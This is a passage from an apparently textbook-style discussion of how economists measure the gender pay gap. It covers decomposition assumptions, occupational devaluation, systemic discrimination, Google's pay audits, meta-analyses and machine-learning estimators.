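*Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps* (Martin Huber, 2015) applies this criticism to the standard decomposition method, which controls for education, occupation and other factors that come after gender and help determine pay. Treating the explained and unexplained parts of the gap as causal effects assumes a model of mediation that is probably too simple.

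*On the Sensitivity of Wage Gap Decompositions* (Huber and Solovyeva, 2020) states the assumptions behind these decompositions. Nothing that influences gender can also influence the wage factors or pay. Among people of the same gender, no unmeasured factor can influence both the wage factors and pay. The regression version also requires pay to be a linear function of the wage factors. Methods that drop this assumption require overlap, which means that every woman must have a comparable man.

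Ability affects both rank and pay, so leaving it out violates the assumption that no missing influence affects both. A more flexible algorithm doesn't solve this, because it relaxes only the assumption of linearity. Huber proposes also controlling for characteristics that people have at birth, which may influence both their careers and their pay. Payroll data rarely include these characteristics, and controlling for them helps only if they capture the missing influences.

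Huber and Solovyeva compared five methods of splitting the gender pay gap into explained and unexplained parts, using wages from 2000 in a long-running survey of Americans born around 1960. The sizes of the two parts generally varied with the method. Adding characteristics from birth made little difference, although the survey may have lacked the important ones. Using recorded characteristics to correct for who had a job noticeably increased both the total gap and the unexplained part.

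Using only people's current characteristics, without their career histories, also made the explained part of the pay gap smaller and the unexplained part larger. Someone who has just become an engineer and someone who has been one for 15 years have the same current occupation, so a model without histories can leave part of the reward for experience unexplained.

### A defence of wage regressions

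Some economists conclude from such problems that studies of discrimination should compare average pay without controlling for education or occupation. Chernozhukov and colleagues disagree, arguing that a regression can measure discrimination in setting wages, while the raw gap mixes this with discrimination in education and careers and with differences in preferences.

Their argument uses a simple causal model. Let G be the gender indicator and let H be *human capital*, a single score that combines education, occupation and other characteristics relevant to work. Neither kind of discrimination is visible in the data:

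discrimination in careers = G + chance

H = γ × G + λ × discrimination in careers + chance

discrimination in wages = G + δ × H + chance

pay = κ × discrimination in wages + θ × H + chance

Here γ (gamma) is the effect of group preferences on human capital, and λ (lambda) is the effect of discrimination on it. The number δ (delta) lets wage discrimination vary with education or occupation, θ (theta) is the reward for human capital, and κ now measures the effect of wage discrimination on pay. Substituting the equations into each other leaves two that use only recorded variables:

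pay = κ × G + (κδ + θ) × H + chance

H = (γ + λ) × G + chance

A regression of pay on gender and human capital therefore gives κ, the effect of wage discrimination. A regression of human capital on gender gives γ + λ, and more data on these variables cannot separate preferences (γ) from discrimination (λ). Without a control for human capital, the coefficient on gender is κ + (γ + λ)(κδ + θ), which measures total discrimination only if γ is zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues think most economists would reject that assumption. They give the example of American firefighters, 90% of whom are men, perhaps partly because more men want the job. They add that such preferences may come from institutions that some people would call discriminatory.

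At the firm where ability doesn't affect pay, κ is zero, γ + λ is −0.25 and θ is 30. The regression correctly shows no wage discrimination, and the raw gap of 7.5 comes entirely from promotions.

The defence depends on the model being right. Men and women with the same human capital must be equally productive, and H must include every source of differences in productivity. No unobserved variable can affect both H and pay, and selection into the sample must not depend on pay. The example with ability breaks these conditions, so its regression doesn't recover κ. Chernozhukov and colleagues say that wage regressions in general "just estimate predictive effects or associations".

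The model also suits schooling better than rank, because an employer decides whom to promote but can say it didn't decide where its staff went to school. If H includes rank, a κ of zero indicates that the employer doesn't discriminate in wages, but it may still discriminate in promotions. An exercise at the end of the textbook's chapter lists the absence of promotion and hiring decisions as a criticism of the model.

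### Does pay fall when women enter an occupation?

Another problem is that an occupation's pay may depend on who does the work. Occupations with more women generally pay less, even after controlling for education and skill. Sociologists have two main explanations that involve discrimination. Under *devaluation*, employers pay less for work because women do it. Under *queuing*, employers prefer to hire men, men take the better-paid occupations, and women get the jobs that men leave.

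Under devaluation, pay should fall after women enter an occupation, whereas under queuing, women should enter after pay has fallen. *Occupational Feminization and Pay* (Levanon, England and Allison, 2009) tested which change came first, using six US censuses from 1950 to 2000. It followed 653 combinations of occupation and industry and checked the results with two simpler classifications of occupations.

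They compared each occupation with its own long-term average, which removes the influence of any characteristic that stays the same, even one that the census doesn't record. They also controlled for pay ten years earlier, education, race, region and an estimate of experience based on age. They modeled men's and women's median hourly wages separately because, if men earned $15 and women $10 in every occupation, occupations with more women would have lower average pay even without any devaluation.

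All six estimates supported devaluation. The coefficients on the log odds that a worker is a woman ranged from −0.009 to −0.028. An occupation that goes from 50% to 73% women would therefore pay about 0.9% to 2.8% less a decade later. The article describes this as the effect of a 1% change in the odds, which overstates it about a hundredfold. In a simpler comparison, occupations where at least two-thirds of workers were women later paid about 6% to 10% less than mixed occupations.

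Evidence for queuing was much weaker. None of the six estimates for the whole period was statistically significant, although some estimates for the 1950s and 1990s showed women entering occupations after pay had fallen.

Timing alone doesn't prove that women's entry caused the fall in pay. The census doesn't measure how the skills needed for an occupation changed, so Levanon and colleagues used education and experience as proxies. Simplification of an occupation could have attracted more women and later reduced pay. Employers might also have simplified jobs in response to women's arrival, and the model would count the resulting fall in pay as devaluation. The data don't follow individual workers, so they can't rule out that the people who entered an occupation differed from those who left in ways the census missed.

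A later study, *A Second Look at the Process of Occupational Feminization and Pay Reduction*, found that the negative association between women's share of an occupation and its pay weakened over time and was no longer significant by 2015. Controlling for education reversed this trend. Women had moved into occupations that require more education, and the rewards for education had grown, which concealed the fall in pay associated with women's entry. Busch (2018) argues in *Occupational Devaluation Due to Feminization?* that devaluation is a cultural phenomenon whose strength can change.

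Even a modest devaluation effect means that occupation isn't a neutral control. One of the invented firms paid everyone in the warehouse $19.20 and everyone in the office $16.80 because warehouse work was heavier. Suppose instead that the two jobs are equally demanding and the firm lowered office pay after women took most of the jobs there. The payroll would be identical, and controlling for department would still explain the whole gap. Men in the office would lose as much as their female colleagues, so comparing men and women in the same job would not reveal the pay cut.

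To detect devaluation, an employer would have to compare different jobs that require similar skill and effort. The employer would have to judge what each job is worth, and couldn't rely on existing pay rates to do so if those rates are suspected of being biased. Levanon and colleagues don't claim that devaluation accounts for most of the gender pay gap.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

The firm with biased promotions discriminates against women without paying them less than men of the same rank. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) offer terms for this in *Systemic Discrimination*. *Direct discrimination* means treating people differently because of their group when everything else the decision-maker knows about them is the same. *Systemic discrimination* is a difference in outcomes that arises when direct discrimination in other decisions changes people's qualifications or the information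 about them. *Total discrimination* is the sum of the two.

An analyst has to choose which decisions to include when measuring discrimination. At the firm where ability doesn't affect pay, a study of pay decisions alone finds no direct discrimination. Including promotions adds 7.5 of systemic discrimination. If the analyst also included schools, biased teaching could count too. Differences that come from outside the chosen decisions don't count as discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) discusses a similar case with two stages of hiring, where one can conclude only that "there is no direct discrimination by the hiring manager".

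Under these definitions, the gap without a control for rank, minus the gap with it, measures the systemic part that comes through promotions, but only if the gap with the control is estimated correctly. At the firm where ability affects pay, women earn 1.4 more than men of the same rank in a model that omits ability, so the subtraction gives 8.9 instead of 7.5.

An experiment avoids this problem by changing one thing at a time. Bohren and colleagues asked a language model to write recommendation letters for science and engineering candidates whose résumés were identical except for male or female names. The letters differed in ways that earlier research had found in letters written by people. For instance, the model wrote that a man "independently spearheaded" projects and that a woman "reliably developed and maintained" software.

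The researchers then recruited 296 hiring managers and gave each of them four fictitious candidates to rate. Managers had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real applicants. There were three kinds of application:

- a man's name with a letter written for a man
- a woman's name with the same letter, apart from the name and pronouns
- a woman's name with a letter written for a woman

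The next table shows men's advantage as a percentage of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary. The figures for direct discrimination are the total minus the systemic part.

| Type of discrimination | What differs | Likelihood of hiring | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Name and pronouns | 2.0 | −11.3 |
| Systemic | Letter | 26.6 | 42.7 |
| Total | Both | 28.6 | 31.4 |

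Changing only the name and pronouns made no significant difference, and the wage estimate slightly favoured women. Almost all of the disadvantage came from the letters. In total, managers expected to pay the men 21% more.

Bohren and colleagues also tried the approach that an auditor with ordinary records might use. They scored the letters for language about ability, leadership, independence and standing out, but controlling for these scores removed almost none of the gap. An auditor would probably have blamed the managers for the rest, although the experiment showed that the letters were responsible. A rich set of controls can therefore omit the feature that matters even when the whole document is available.

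The experiment shows that differences in letters can cause a pay gap, but it does not show how much they contribute to the gap in real workplaces. A language model wrote the letters, and managers who know a candidate personally may rely on letters less.

A second experiment tested for racial discrimination using fictitious applicants for real vacancies at car-industry employers. Among applicants without experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. Among experienced applicants, the difference was only about 4 points. But bias in the first job search leaves Black applicants with less experience for the next one. Bohren and colleagues combined the callback rates with a survey of hiring managers and a count of local vacancies. They estimated that total discrimination in the second search was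 about twice the direct discrimination that a comparison of equally experienced applicants would detect.

### Google: equal pay within levels

Google's pay audits led to a public dispute about the difference between equal pay within ranks and fair access to them. The company gives each employee a *level*, or pay grade. According to its pay-equity analyst Lauren Barbato, quoted by Jones in *Google finds that almost half of its wage inequality can be attributed*, it calculates a suggested salary from the market rate for the job, location, level and performance rating. Managers can change the suggestion if they give a reason. Google then looks for unexplained differences between men and women in similar jobs and raises pay where it finds them. Google's *Our focus on pay equity* reported that an analysis of 52 job categories in late 2016 had found no gender pay gap.

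*At Google, a Rarity* (Shoot, 2019) reported that the 2018 analysis covered 91% of Google's employees. Because of the analysis, Google paid an additional $9.7 million to more than 10,000 people, and men received the larger share. In one large group of software engineers, managers had used their discretion to raise women's pay more often than men's.

Women who were suing Google over pay argued that it placed women at lower levels than men with similar qualifications. One of them, Kelly Ellis, said Google hired her at a level usually meant for new graduates, although she had four years of experience, and soon afterwards put a man with similar experience one level higher. The women's lawyer, James Finberg, called it "very disappointing" that Google had raised the pay of 8,000 male engineers instead of dealing with inequities that harmed women, according to WGBH's *Google pay study finds it underpaid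 men for some jobs* (2019).

Google denied paying women less. However, Bend Bulletin's *Google discovers that company wage gap favors women* reported that the company agreed that comparing people with similar job titles was an incomplete measure of equity, and that it announced a review of levels, performance ratings and promotions.

Google and its critics could both be right, because an employer can underpay men within a level and still place too many women below the level they deserve. The raises might even have been a mistake. If women had to be better than men to reach the same level, as at the firm where senior women averaged 90, managers may have had good reason to pay them more. Google controlled for performance ratings, which would capture some of this difference if the ratings were fair. We can't tell from the amounts Google paid out which explanation is correct.

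Testing the women's claim requires a model with level as the outcome instead of a control. The model would compare the starting levels, and later the promotion rates, of men and women with the same education and experience. In June 2022 Google agreed to pay $118 million to settle the lawsuit, which by then covered about 15,500 women in California. Google admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether it had placed women at too low a level. Under the settlement, an independent expert was to review how Google assigns levels to new employees.

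## Which wage factors explain the gap in published studies?

Google could control for level and performance rating because it recorded both for every employee. Economists who study a whole country can use only the wage factors recorded in a survey or census, and they choose different ones. They have published hundreds of estimates, enough to compare how much each factor changes the gap.

### Education and experience explain less than they used to

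Blau and Kahn (2017), in *The Gender Wage Gap*, measured the American gap from 1980 to 2010 with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of families. The gap fell considerably. By 2010 the usual human capital factors, such as education and experience, together explained little of the remaining gap, but occupation and industry were still important. The gap fell much more slowly among the highest earners, and by 2010 it was noticeably larger for them than for everyone else.

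A factor can stop explaining the gap if women catch up with men on it, even if employers still reward it just as much. In the invented market where men earn $1 more an hour for each year of experience and women have two years less experience, experience explains $2 of the gap. If women came within half a year of men, it would explain only 50 cents, although each year would still be worth $1 an hour.

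A model with only education and experience leaves most of the 2010 American gender pay gap unexplained, but adding occupation and industry explains a large part of it. An economist who thinks women choose occupations freely will prefer the longer list of factors, while one who suspects discrimination in hiring and promotion has reason to look at the shorter list too.

### What happens when a study leaves a factor out

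A *meta-analysis* treats the results of earlier studies as data. Weichselbaumer and Winter-Ebmer (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of the International Gender Wage Gap*, collected 1,535 estimates from 263 papers, covering more than 60 countries from the 1960s to the 1990s. The average raw gap fell from 51 log points in the 1960s to 26 in the 1990s. (A *log point* is a difference of 0.01 in the logarithm of pay, or roughly 1% when the gap is small.) The unexplained gap fell only from 23 log points to 19. As a share of the raw gap, it rose from 45% to 73%, mostly because women had caught up in education and training. The mix of countries also changed, with American estimates falling from 65% of the total to 23%.

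In a few countries, including the Philippines and Costa Rica, women's recorded characteristics were better than men's, so the unexplained gap was larger than the raw gap.

A newer meta-analysis, *The Gender Wage Gap in Britain* (Laroche, Bryson and colleagues, 2026), gathered 870 estimates for the United Kingdom alone, from 90 studies published between 1974 and 2024. The raw gap averaged 25 log points and the adjusted gap 13, so the recorded factors typically accounted for about half of the raw gap.

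Both teams recorded which factors each estimate left out, then used a regression to see how each omission changed the reported gap. Weichselbaumer and Winter-Ebmer also ran a version that compares only estimates from the same paper, country and period. This version is a better test of how the choice of factors affects the gap, because studies that control for occupation may differ from other studies in many unrecorded ways.

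The next table shows how much the reported gap changes, in log points, when a study leaves a factor out. A positive number means that controlling for the factor makes the gap smaller. Asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Factor left out | International, all estimates | International, same paper and data | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience (UK: experience or age) | −2.0 | +8.6* | +3.5* |
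| Education | – | – | +2.8 |
| Time with current employer | +3.5* | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| Occupation | +0.2 | +3.0* | +2.9 |
| Women's share of the occupation | +5.7* | +5.4* | +1.0 |
| Industry | +1.9 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Union membership | +4.0 | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| Marital status | −5.5* | +6.9* | +4.4* |
| Having children | +1.6 | −5.1 | −2.5 |

Women's share of the occupation has the most consistent effect in the international data. Weichselbaumer and Winter-Ebmer suggest this could be because women prefer certain occupations whose pay correctly reflects productivity, or because discrimination in schooling and hiring crowds them into those occupations. If discrimination is the reason, controlling for women's share hides some of it. The British figure is much smaller, but only about 6% of the British estimates controlled for this factor.

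The estimated effect of leaving out marital status changes sign between analyses. Weichselbaumer and Winter-Ebmer explain their estimate of −5.5 by suggesting that marriage makes men more productive at work and women less so, and that a model without marital status therefore understates the gap. That seems backwards, because if marriage did widen the difference in productivity, leaving out marital status should make the unexplained gap larger. The gap does get larger in their own comparison within papers and in the British analysis, so the negative figure probably comes from other differences between the studies.

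The British coefficients also need careful interpretation, because Laroche and colleagues analysed 315 raw gaps together with 555 adjusted ones. Raw gaps leave out every factor, and with so many of them in the sample it is hard to separate the effect of omitting education from the effect of omitting experience.

There is some evidence that small British studies overstated the pay gap. The average of all estimates, raw and adjusted, was 18.6 log points. Laroche and colleagues used nine methods to correct this average for selective publication. Eight lowered it to between 9.4 and 15.1, and the ninth raised it to 21.4. Only 385 of the estimates came with the standard errors that such methods usually need.

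### Actual and potential experience

Many surveys don't record how long people have worked. Half of the estimates in the international meta-analysis used *potential experience* instead, which is age minus years of education minus six. A 40-year-old with 16 years of education has 18 years of potential experience, even if she spent five of them at home with children. The model therefore predicts too high a wage for her, and the shortfall in her actual wage becomes part of the unexplained gap.

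Weichselbaumer and Winter-Ebmer estimate that this adds 1.8 log points on average. The figure matches the mean of seven versions of their analysis, which weight the studies differently. The seven estimates range from −3.6 to +5.3, so an increase is plausible but its size is uncertain.

They treat the use of potential experience as an error, which makes sense if actual experience is a legitimate wage factor. Someone who thinks women shouldn't lose pay for years spent on childcare may find the larger gap estimated with potential experience more informative, as long as nobody mistakes it for the pay gap between men and women with equal experience.

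Measures of actual experience account for past breaks from work but not expected ones. Some economists argue that women who expect to take time out invest less in training or choose different occupations long before any break. Laroche and colleagues point out that surveys rarely measure such expectations. The data would look the same if employers refused to train young women because they expected the women to leave.

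A few surveys record people's attitudes and personality. Alan Manning and Joanna Swaffield used a study of Britons born in 1970 to test whether traits measured in late childhood could explain the pay gap at age 30. According to Laroche and colleagues, accounting for differences such as how much people cared about a career reduced the unexplained gap only modestly.

### Long hours and inflexible schedules

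Hours affect the gap in hourly pay as well as weekly pay if employers pay more per hour to people who work long hours. Claudia Goldin made this argument in *A Grand Gender Convergence* (2014), and economists now often call jobs that pay this way "greedy jobs".

Suppose a law firm pays $50 an hour to lawyers who work 40 hours a week and $65 an hour to those who work 60. Half of the men and a fifth of the women work 60 hours. Men then average $57.50 an hour and women $53, a gap of $4.50, even though men and women who work the same hours earn the same hourly rate. Controlling for hours would explain the whole gap, but it would not show whether 60-hour lawyers are worth $15 an hour more to the firm, or whether the firm could divide the work differently.

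Laroche and colleagues describe women at the top of the pay scale as accepting lower wages in exchange for more flexible schedules that let them combine work and family. In this account, the schedule is partly a choice, but fewer men face that choice. The same is true of Uber drivers' choice to avoid areas they found unsafe.

The evidence that the gap is larger in high-paying jobs is mixed. Blau and Kahn found this pattern in the United States. *Does the Gender Wage Gap Originate at Labor Market Entry?* (Kim, 2026) found that by 2016–2019 the adjusted gap among recent graduates in South Korea had effectively closed at the 10th percentile of wages but was still around 5% at the 90th. Kim considers this consistent with Goldin's argument, but employers keeping women out of the best jobs would also produce this pattern. The British meta-analysis found no statistically significant differences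 in the gap across the wage distribution.

The estimated gap depends partly on how a study measures pay. Weichselbaumer and Winter-Ebmer compared estimates within the same paper and found that gaps based on daily, monthly or annual earnings were about 10 log points larger than those based on hourly wages. British studies limited to full-time workers reported gaps 4.8 log points smaller than other studies did. Women are more likely to work part-time, and part-time jobs in Britain tend to pay less per hour.

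### Children

Because of how the decomposition works, having children appears to explain almost none of the pay gap in the table, although much research finds that motherhood lowers women's pay.

Suppose everyone without children earns $20 an hour, fathers earn $21, mothers earn $17, and half of each gender has children. Men then average $20.50 and women $18.50, a raw gap of $2. Because equal shares of men and women are parents, parenthood counts as explaining none of the gap. All $2 goes into the unexplained part, even though the whole gap comes from what happens to pay after people have children. To show this, a model has to let children affect men's and women's pay differently and report those effects.

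Economists therefore often follow mothers and fathers before and after a birth, and call the lasting difference that opens up between them the *child penalty*. Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Gabriel Leite-Mariante (2025) estimated a penalty of 49% in employment, not wages, for South Korea, which Kim cites as one of the largest among advanced economies. Lost employment affects wages later, when mothers return to work with less experience than men of the same age. A model that controls for actual experience will count the part of the wage gap that comes from those lost years as explained.

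A child penalty alone doesn't show why mothers earn less. A couple may decide that the mother should stay at home, she may have no affordable childcare, or her employer may stop promoting her. Laroche and colleagues put most weight on social norms and on how couples divide work. They also note that new fathers often receive a pay premium, perhaps because the fathers are more committed or only because their employers believe they are. Policies that encourage fathers to spend time at home have been only partly successful.

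Motherhood doesn't explain the whole pay gap in Britain. Laroche and colleagues cite studies in which childless women earned less than similar childless men, and in which a gap already existed in people's mid-twenties, before most of them became parents. An employer who expects a childless woman to have children might still pay her less, so these comparisons don't completely remove the effects of motherhood.

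### Employers

Many surveys record a worker's industry but not which company she works for. If men are more likely than women to work for companies that pay everyone well, the resulting pay difference becomes part of the unexplained gap.

*Bargaining, Sorting, and the Gender Wage Gap* (2016), by David Card, Ana Rute Cardoso and Patrick Kline, distinguishes two ways employers can contribute to the gap. *Sorting* means women work for lower-paying companies. *Bargaining* means women get less of the extra pay that a generous company offers.

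Suppose company A pays men $4 an hour above the going rate and women $3 above it, while company B pays everyone the going rate. A employs 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The extra pay averages $2.40 for men and $1.20 for women, so it creates a gap of $1.20:

- sorting: (0.6 − 0.4) × $4 = $0.80
- bargaining: 0.4 × ($4 − $3) = $0.40

An economist with data on both companies can measure the whole $1.20 gap. If company A audits its own payroll, it will find that its women earn $1 less than its men, but it can't detect the sorting between companies. Company B will find nothing wrong. This matters for the standard of employer responsibility because the 80 cents due to sorting depends on wages at both companies, even if A's hiring practices caused it.

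"Bargaining" describes only how much of the extra pay women receive, not whether they negotiate badly. They might receive less because they ask for less, as women on Hired did, or because the company refuses them what it gives men. Sorting is just as ambiguous, since women may choose a company near home or fail to get an offer from a better-paying one.

Laroche and colleagues say that where people work can have a substantial effect on the British gap. Studies that left out company size reported gaps 1.7 log points larger, but the difference was not statistically significant. Size is a crude substitute for knowing the employer, because two companies with 500 workers each can pay very differently.

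### South Korea: a small gap among new graduates

South Korea's pay gap among full-time workers was 29.3% in 2023, the largest of any OECD country. Kim examined whether women already earn less when they start work. In a survey of recent college graduates from 2008 to 2019, the raw gap was around 12%. Controlling for educational background, age and job characteristics, including company size and industry, reduced it to 3.3%. Correcting for who had a job did not change this figure.

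Kim then applied the same methods to a survey of workers of all ages. Among college-educated workers, the adjusted gap was 7% at ages 24 to 35 and 16% at ages 24 to 55. Among all workers, it was 8% and 26% in the same age ranges. The wider range includes the younger workers, so the gap among people over 35 must be larger than the gap for the whole range.

Kim concludes that most of the national gap arises after people enter the labour market. Studies that follow the same people over time support this. Manning and Swaffield found a gap near zero among new British workers and one of about 25 log points ten years later. The gap among American college graduates grew by about 34 log points early in their careers.

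But the conclusion depends partly on which factors the model controls for. The raw gap at entry was already 12%, about two-fifths of the national figure, although the two numbers cover different groups. Most of the entry gap disappears only after controlling for field of study and type of job. If large companies prefer to hire men, that discrimination happens at entry, and controlling for company size hides it. Older Korean women also grew up in a different period from today's graduates, so comparing age groups mixes the effects of a career with differences between generations.

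The British meta-analysis found little relationship between workers' ages and the gap, which seems to contradict Manning and Swaffield. But most of the British estimates came from samples that covered several age groups. About 85% included people aged 22 to 29, and nearly as many included people in their thirties. Because the samples covered such similar ages, the meta-analysis could easily miss a gap that grows with age.

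### China: job seekers' résumés

*The Gender Pay Gap in China* (Bai, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used résumés that job seekers posted online in 2015. Women reported an average salary of 66,503 yuan a year and men 92,918, so women earned 71.57% as much as men. In earlier household surveys, women's pay was 80% to 87% of men's in 1988 and 1995, and 71% to 75% in 2007 and 2013.

The résumés gave each person's degree, type of university, age and years of work. Men and women had almost the same level of education, but men had about one more year of work experience. Differences in human capital explained only 18.53% of the gap. Bai and colleagues describe the other 81.47% as potentially due to discrimination.

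Unmarried women earned 81% as much as unmarried men, while married women earned 67% as much as married men. The unexplained gap was more than twice as large among the married. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that married women face more discrimination, but that reading is too strong. Annual salaries depend on working hours as well as hourly pay, and human capital doesn't cover the kind of job someone has, so differences in hours or jobs could account for some of the unexplained gap.

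Yet Bai and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey in which married women spent 225 minutes a day on housework and family care, compared with 81 minutes for married men. Unmarried women spent 37 minutes and unmarried men 23. They argue that family work leaves married women less time for paid work and pushes some into lower-paying occupations. If so, part of what they count as potential discrimination by employers comes from the way couples divide housework. Many people would still call that unfair, but paying equally for equal work would not remove that part of the gap.

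### How much depends on the list of factors?

Published studies agree that recorded wage factors usually account for part of the gap, and that some of it nearly always remains. In the British meta-analysis, only two studies clearly favoured women, and both concerned the heads of universities. The share that remains varies widely:

| Source | Workers | Factors | Unexplained share of the raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
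| Kim | Recent Korean graduates, 2008–2019 | Education, age, job characteristics | About 28% |
| Laroche and colleagues | British workers, many periods | Varies by study | About 52% |
| Weichselbaumer and Winter-Ebmer | Many countries, 1990s | Varies by study | 73% |
| Bai and colleagues | Unmarried Chinese job seekers, 2015 | Human capital | 73% |
| Bai and colleagues | Married Chinese job seekers, 2015 | Human capital | 87% |

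The list of wage factors clearly contributes to the differences between studies. The Korean model controls for the job a graduate found, while the Chinese model mainly controls for the characteristics people brought to the labour market. But the two Chinese rows come from the same source and use the same kind of decomposition, so the list can't explain the difference between them.

The choice of sample often affects the measured gap more than any single wage factor does. In the international meta-analysis, studies of single people reported gaps 14.1 log points smaller than studies of the whole population. The gap was 10.5 points smaller in high-prestige occupations and 7.7 points smaller among people new to the labour market. It was 6.8 points larger in studies of married people. Leaving out a factor changed the gap by at most 5.7 points in the same version of the analysis. Whether the researchers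 were men or women made no consistent difference to the results.

Weichselbaumer and Winter-Ebmer also found that characteristics of the data alone accounted for about 20% of the variation in reported gaps, and researchers' methods alone for about 12%. These figures may overlap, since economists with poor data can't include many wage factors. Most of the variation had other causes, including differences between countries and periods. Laroche and colleagues likewise found that the sample mattered more than the statistical technique, but controlling for experience and marital status still made a clear difference.

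The choice of sample and factors can hide a trend. The unexplained gaps that researchers reported for the 1960s through the 1990s showed no decline. But when Weichselbaumer and Winter-Ebmer estimated what every study would have found if it had covered only single people and included every control, the gap fell by 0.17 log points a year. For Britain, Laroche and colleagues estimate a decline of about 0.3 log points a year after accounting for differences between studies. In an earlier American meta-analysis, T. D. Stanley and Stephen Jarrell (1998) found a fall of more than 1 log point a year and predicted that the unexplained gap would disappear in 2001.

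## Do machine-learning methods give a better estimate of the unexplained gap?

Two economists with the same data and the same list of wage factors can report different gaps because they may combine the factors differently. Most published studies use a linear regression, which adds up a separate amount for each factor. More flexible methods let the amount for one factor depend on another, choose among thousands of candidate factors, or compare women only with men who closely resemble them.

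### When adding up factors goes wrong

Suppose a firm pays $30 an hour to engineers with a degree and $20 to everyone else, whatever their gender. Half of its men and half of its women have a degree, and half of each group are engineers, but a larger share of the men are both.

| Group | Hourly pay | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers with a degree | $30 | 40 | 25 |
| Engineers without a degree | $20 | 10 | 25 |
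| Other staff with a degree | $20 | 10 | 25 |
| Other staff without a degree | $20 | 40 | 25 |

Men average $24 and women $22.50. A linear regression estimates one amount for having a degree and another for being an engineer. Equal shares of men and women have degrees, and equal shares are engineers, so neither factor explains any of the gap and the whole $1.50 counts as unexplained. Adding an *interaction*, a factor that equals 1 only for engineers with a degree, reduces the unexplained gap to zero. In other data, leaving out an interaction could hide a gap instead of creating one.

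Analysts can add interactions by hand, but there are soon too many to consider. In *Closing the U.S. gender wage gap requires understanding its heterogeneity*, Bach, Chernozhukov and Spindler (2018) started with 16 characteristics of American workers. After splitting categories such as occupation and pairing the characteristics with each other, they had 4,382 terms for college graduates.

### Choosing factors automatically

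With thousands of terms, ordinary least squares can mistake chance patterns for real ones, especially in small datasets. *LASSO* (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) limits this by charging a price for every coefficient. It minimizes

squared error + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients

A higher λ sets more coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those factors from the model.

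LASSO is designed for prediction, so it can drop a factor that matters for the pay gap. Suppose a safety certificate adds 50 cents to hourly pay, and 90% of men and 10% of women have one. The certificate explains 40 cents of the gap. But if hourly pay has a standard deviation of $6, the certificate accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in pay. LASSO may therefore remove it, and the 40 cents would become part of the unexplained gap.

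A method called *double selection* prevents this:

1. Use LASSO to choose the factors that predict pay.
2. Use LASSO again to choose the factors that predict gender.
3. Run an ordinary regression of pay on gender and every factor chosen in either step.

The certificate predicts gender very well, so the second step keeps it.

### Comparing women with similar men

*Matching* doesn't need a formula for pay. In its simplest form, the analyst compares each woman's pay with that of men who have exactly the same recorded wage factors, then averages the differences. At the firm with the engineers, this gives a gap of zero, even if the analyst hasn't thought of the interaction.

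Matching requires *overlap*, which means that the data must include comparable men for each woman. If no man in the data is a part-time nurse, matching gives no estimate for women who are. A linear regression still gives one, by combining data on men who are full-time nurses with data on men who work part-time in other jobs. That estimate may be right, but there are no male part-time nurses in the data to check it against.

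Exact matches become rare as the list of factors grows, so analysts often match on the *propensity score*, the estimated probability that someone with a given set of wage factors is a woman. Two people with the same score may have different jobs, but if the score is accurate, the matched men and women have similar wage factors on average.

*Doubly robust* estimation combines a pay formula with a propensity score. Suppose women earn $23 on average and the men's formula predicts $25 for them, a gap of $2. The analyst then tests the formula on men, using the propensity score to give the most weight to men whose wage factors are typical of women. If these men earn 50 cents less than predicted on average, the formula predicts too much for people with such wage factors, and the estimated gap falls to $1.50. With enough data, the estimate is correct if either the pay formula or the propensity score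 is correct.

### Switzerland: 180 estimates from the same factors

*The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (Strittmatter and Wunsch, 2021) measured how much these choices matter. It used a 2016 survey covering 1.7 million employees, almost a third of all employees in Switzerland. Employers reported the wages, usually straight from their payroll systems. The study kept the same list of wage factors throughout and combined six estimation methods with three ways of including the factors and five definitions of overlap. Doing this separately for the private and public sectors gave 180 estimates.

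Overlap was a serious problem even in such a large dataset. The next table shows the share of women who had no comparable man.

| Factors on which a man must match | Private sector | Public sector |
|---|---|---|
| Management position, education and age | 0% | Almost 0% |
| All factors with a sizeable effect on men's pay | 39% | 20% |
| The ten most important factors | 55% | 32% |
| Every recorded factor | 89% | 70% |

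Matching on every factor divides the private sector's 1.13 million employees into as many as 844,100 groups. It also shows how differently men and women work, as 85% of the men in the sector had full-time jobs, compared with 41% of the women.

Strittmatter and Wunsch recommend matching exactly on a few important factors and then, within each group, on a propensity score that uses all the factors. They illustrate this with the second definition of overlap in the table. The steps below show each reduction in the unexplained gap as a percentage of the standard estimate.

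| | Private sector | Public sector |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 18.6% | 13.9% |
| Unexplained gap, standard decomposition | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| Reduction from requiring overlap | 5% | 4% |
| Reduction from adding interactions and curves | 5% | 19% |
| Reduction from matching instead of a pay formula | 13% | 26% |
| Unexplained gap, recommended method | 6.0% | 3.2% |

In total, the unexplained gap fell by 23% in the private sector and 50% in the public sector. Most of the fall came from the last two changes, which affected how the same women were compared, rather than from leaving women out.

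The 6.0% describes only the 61% of women in the private sector who had comparable men. If the other 39% had an unexplained gap of 10%, the average for all women in the sector would be about 7.6%, close to the standard estimate. Strittmatter and Wunsch acknowledge that nothing is known about unequal pay among women without comparable men. They describe a less strict rule that would exclude only 19% of women in the private sector and 10% in the public sector.

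Machine learning contributed little to these results. Using LASSO to select from up to 615 terms gave nearly the same gap as including all of them, although Strittmatter and Wunsch expect automatic selection to help more in smaller datasets. Not every flexible method reduced the gap. Under four of the five definitions of overlap, reweighting men by their propensity scores, without matching, gave public-sector gaps 5% to 24% larger than the decomposition did.

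The recommended method compares people with the same recorded factors better, but those factors include management position. At the firm that promoted half of its men and a quarter of its women, matching on rank would show no gap, just as the regression did. The Swiss data also lack actual work experience, so some of the remaining gaps of 6.0% and 3.2% may reflect career breaks.

### A model trained on 24 million résumés

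Most studies describe a career only by current occupation and number of years worked, so they treat a manager who used to be an engineer the same as one who used to be a secretary if both have worked equally long. An ordinary regression cannot include the full history, because ten years spent in any of 330 occupations could produce more than 10²⁵ different careers.

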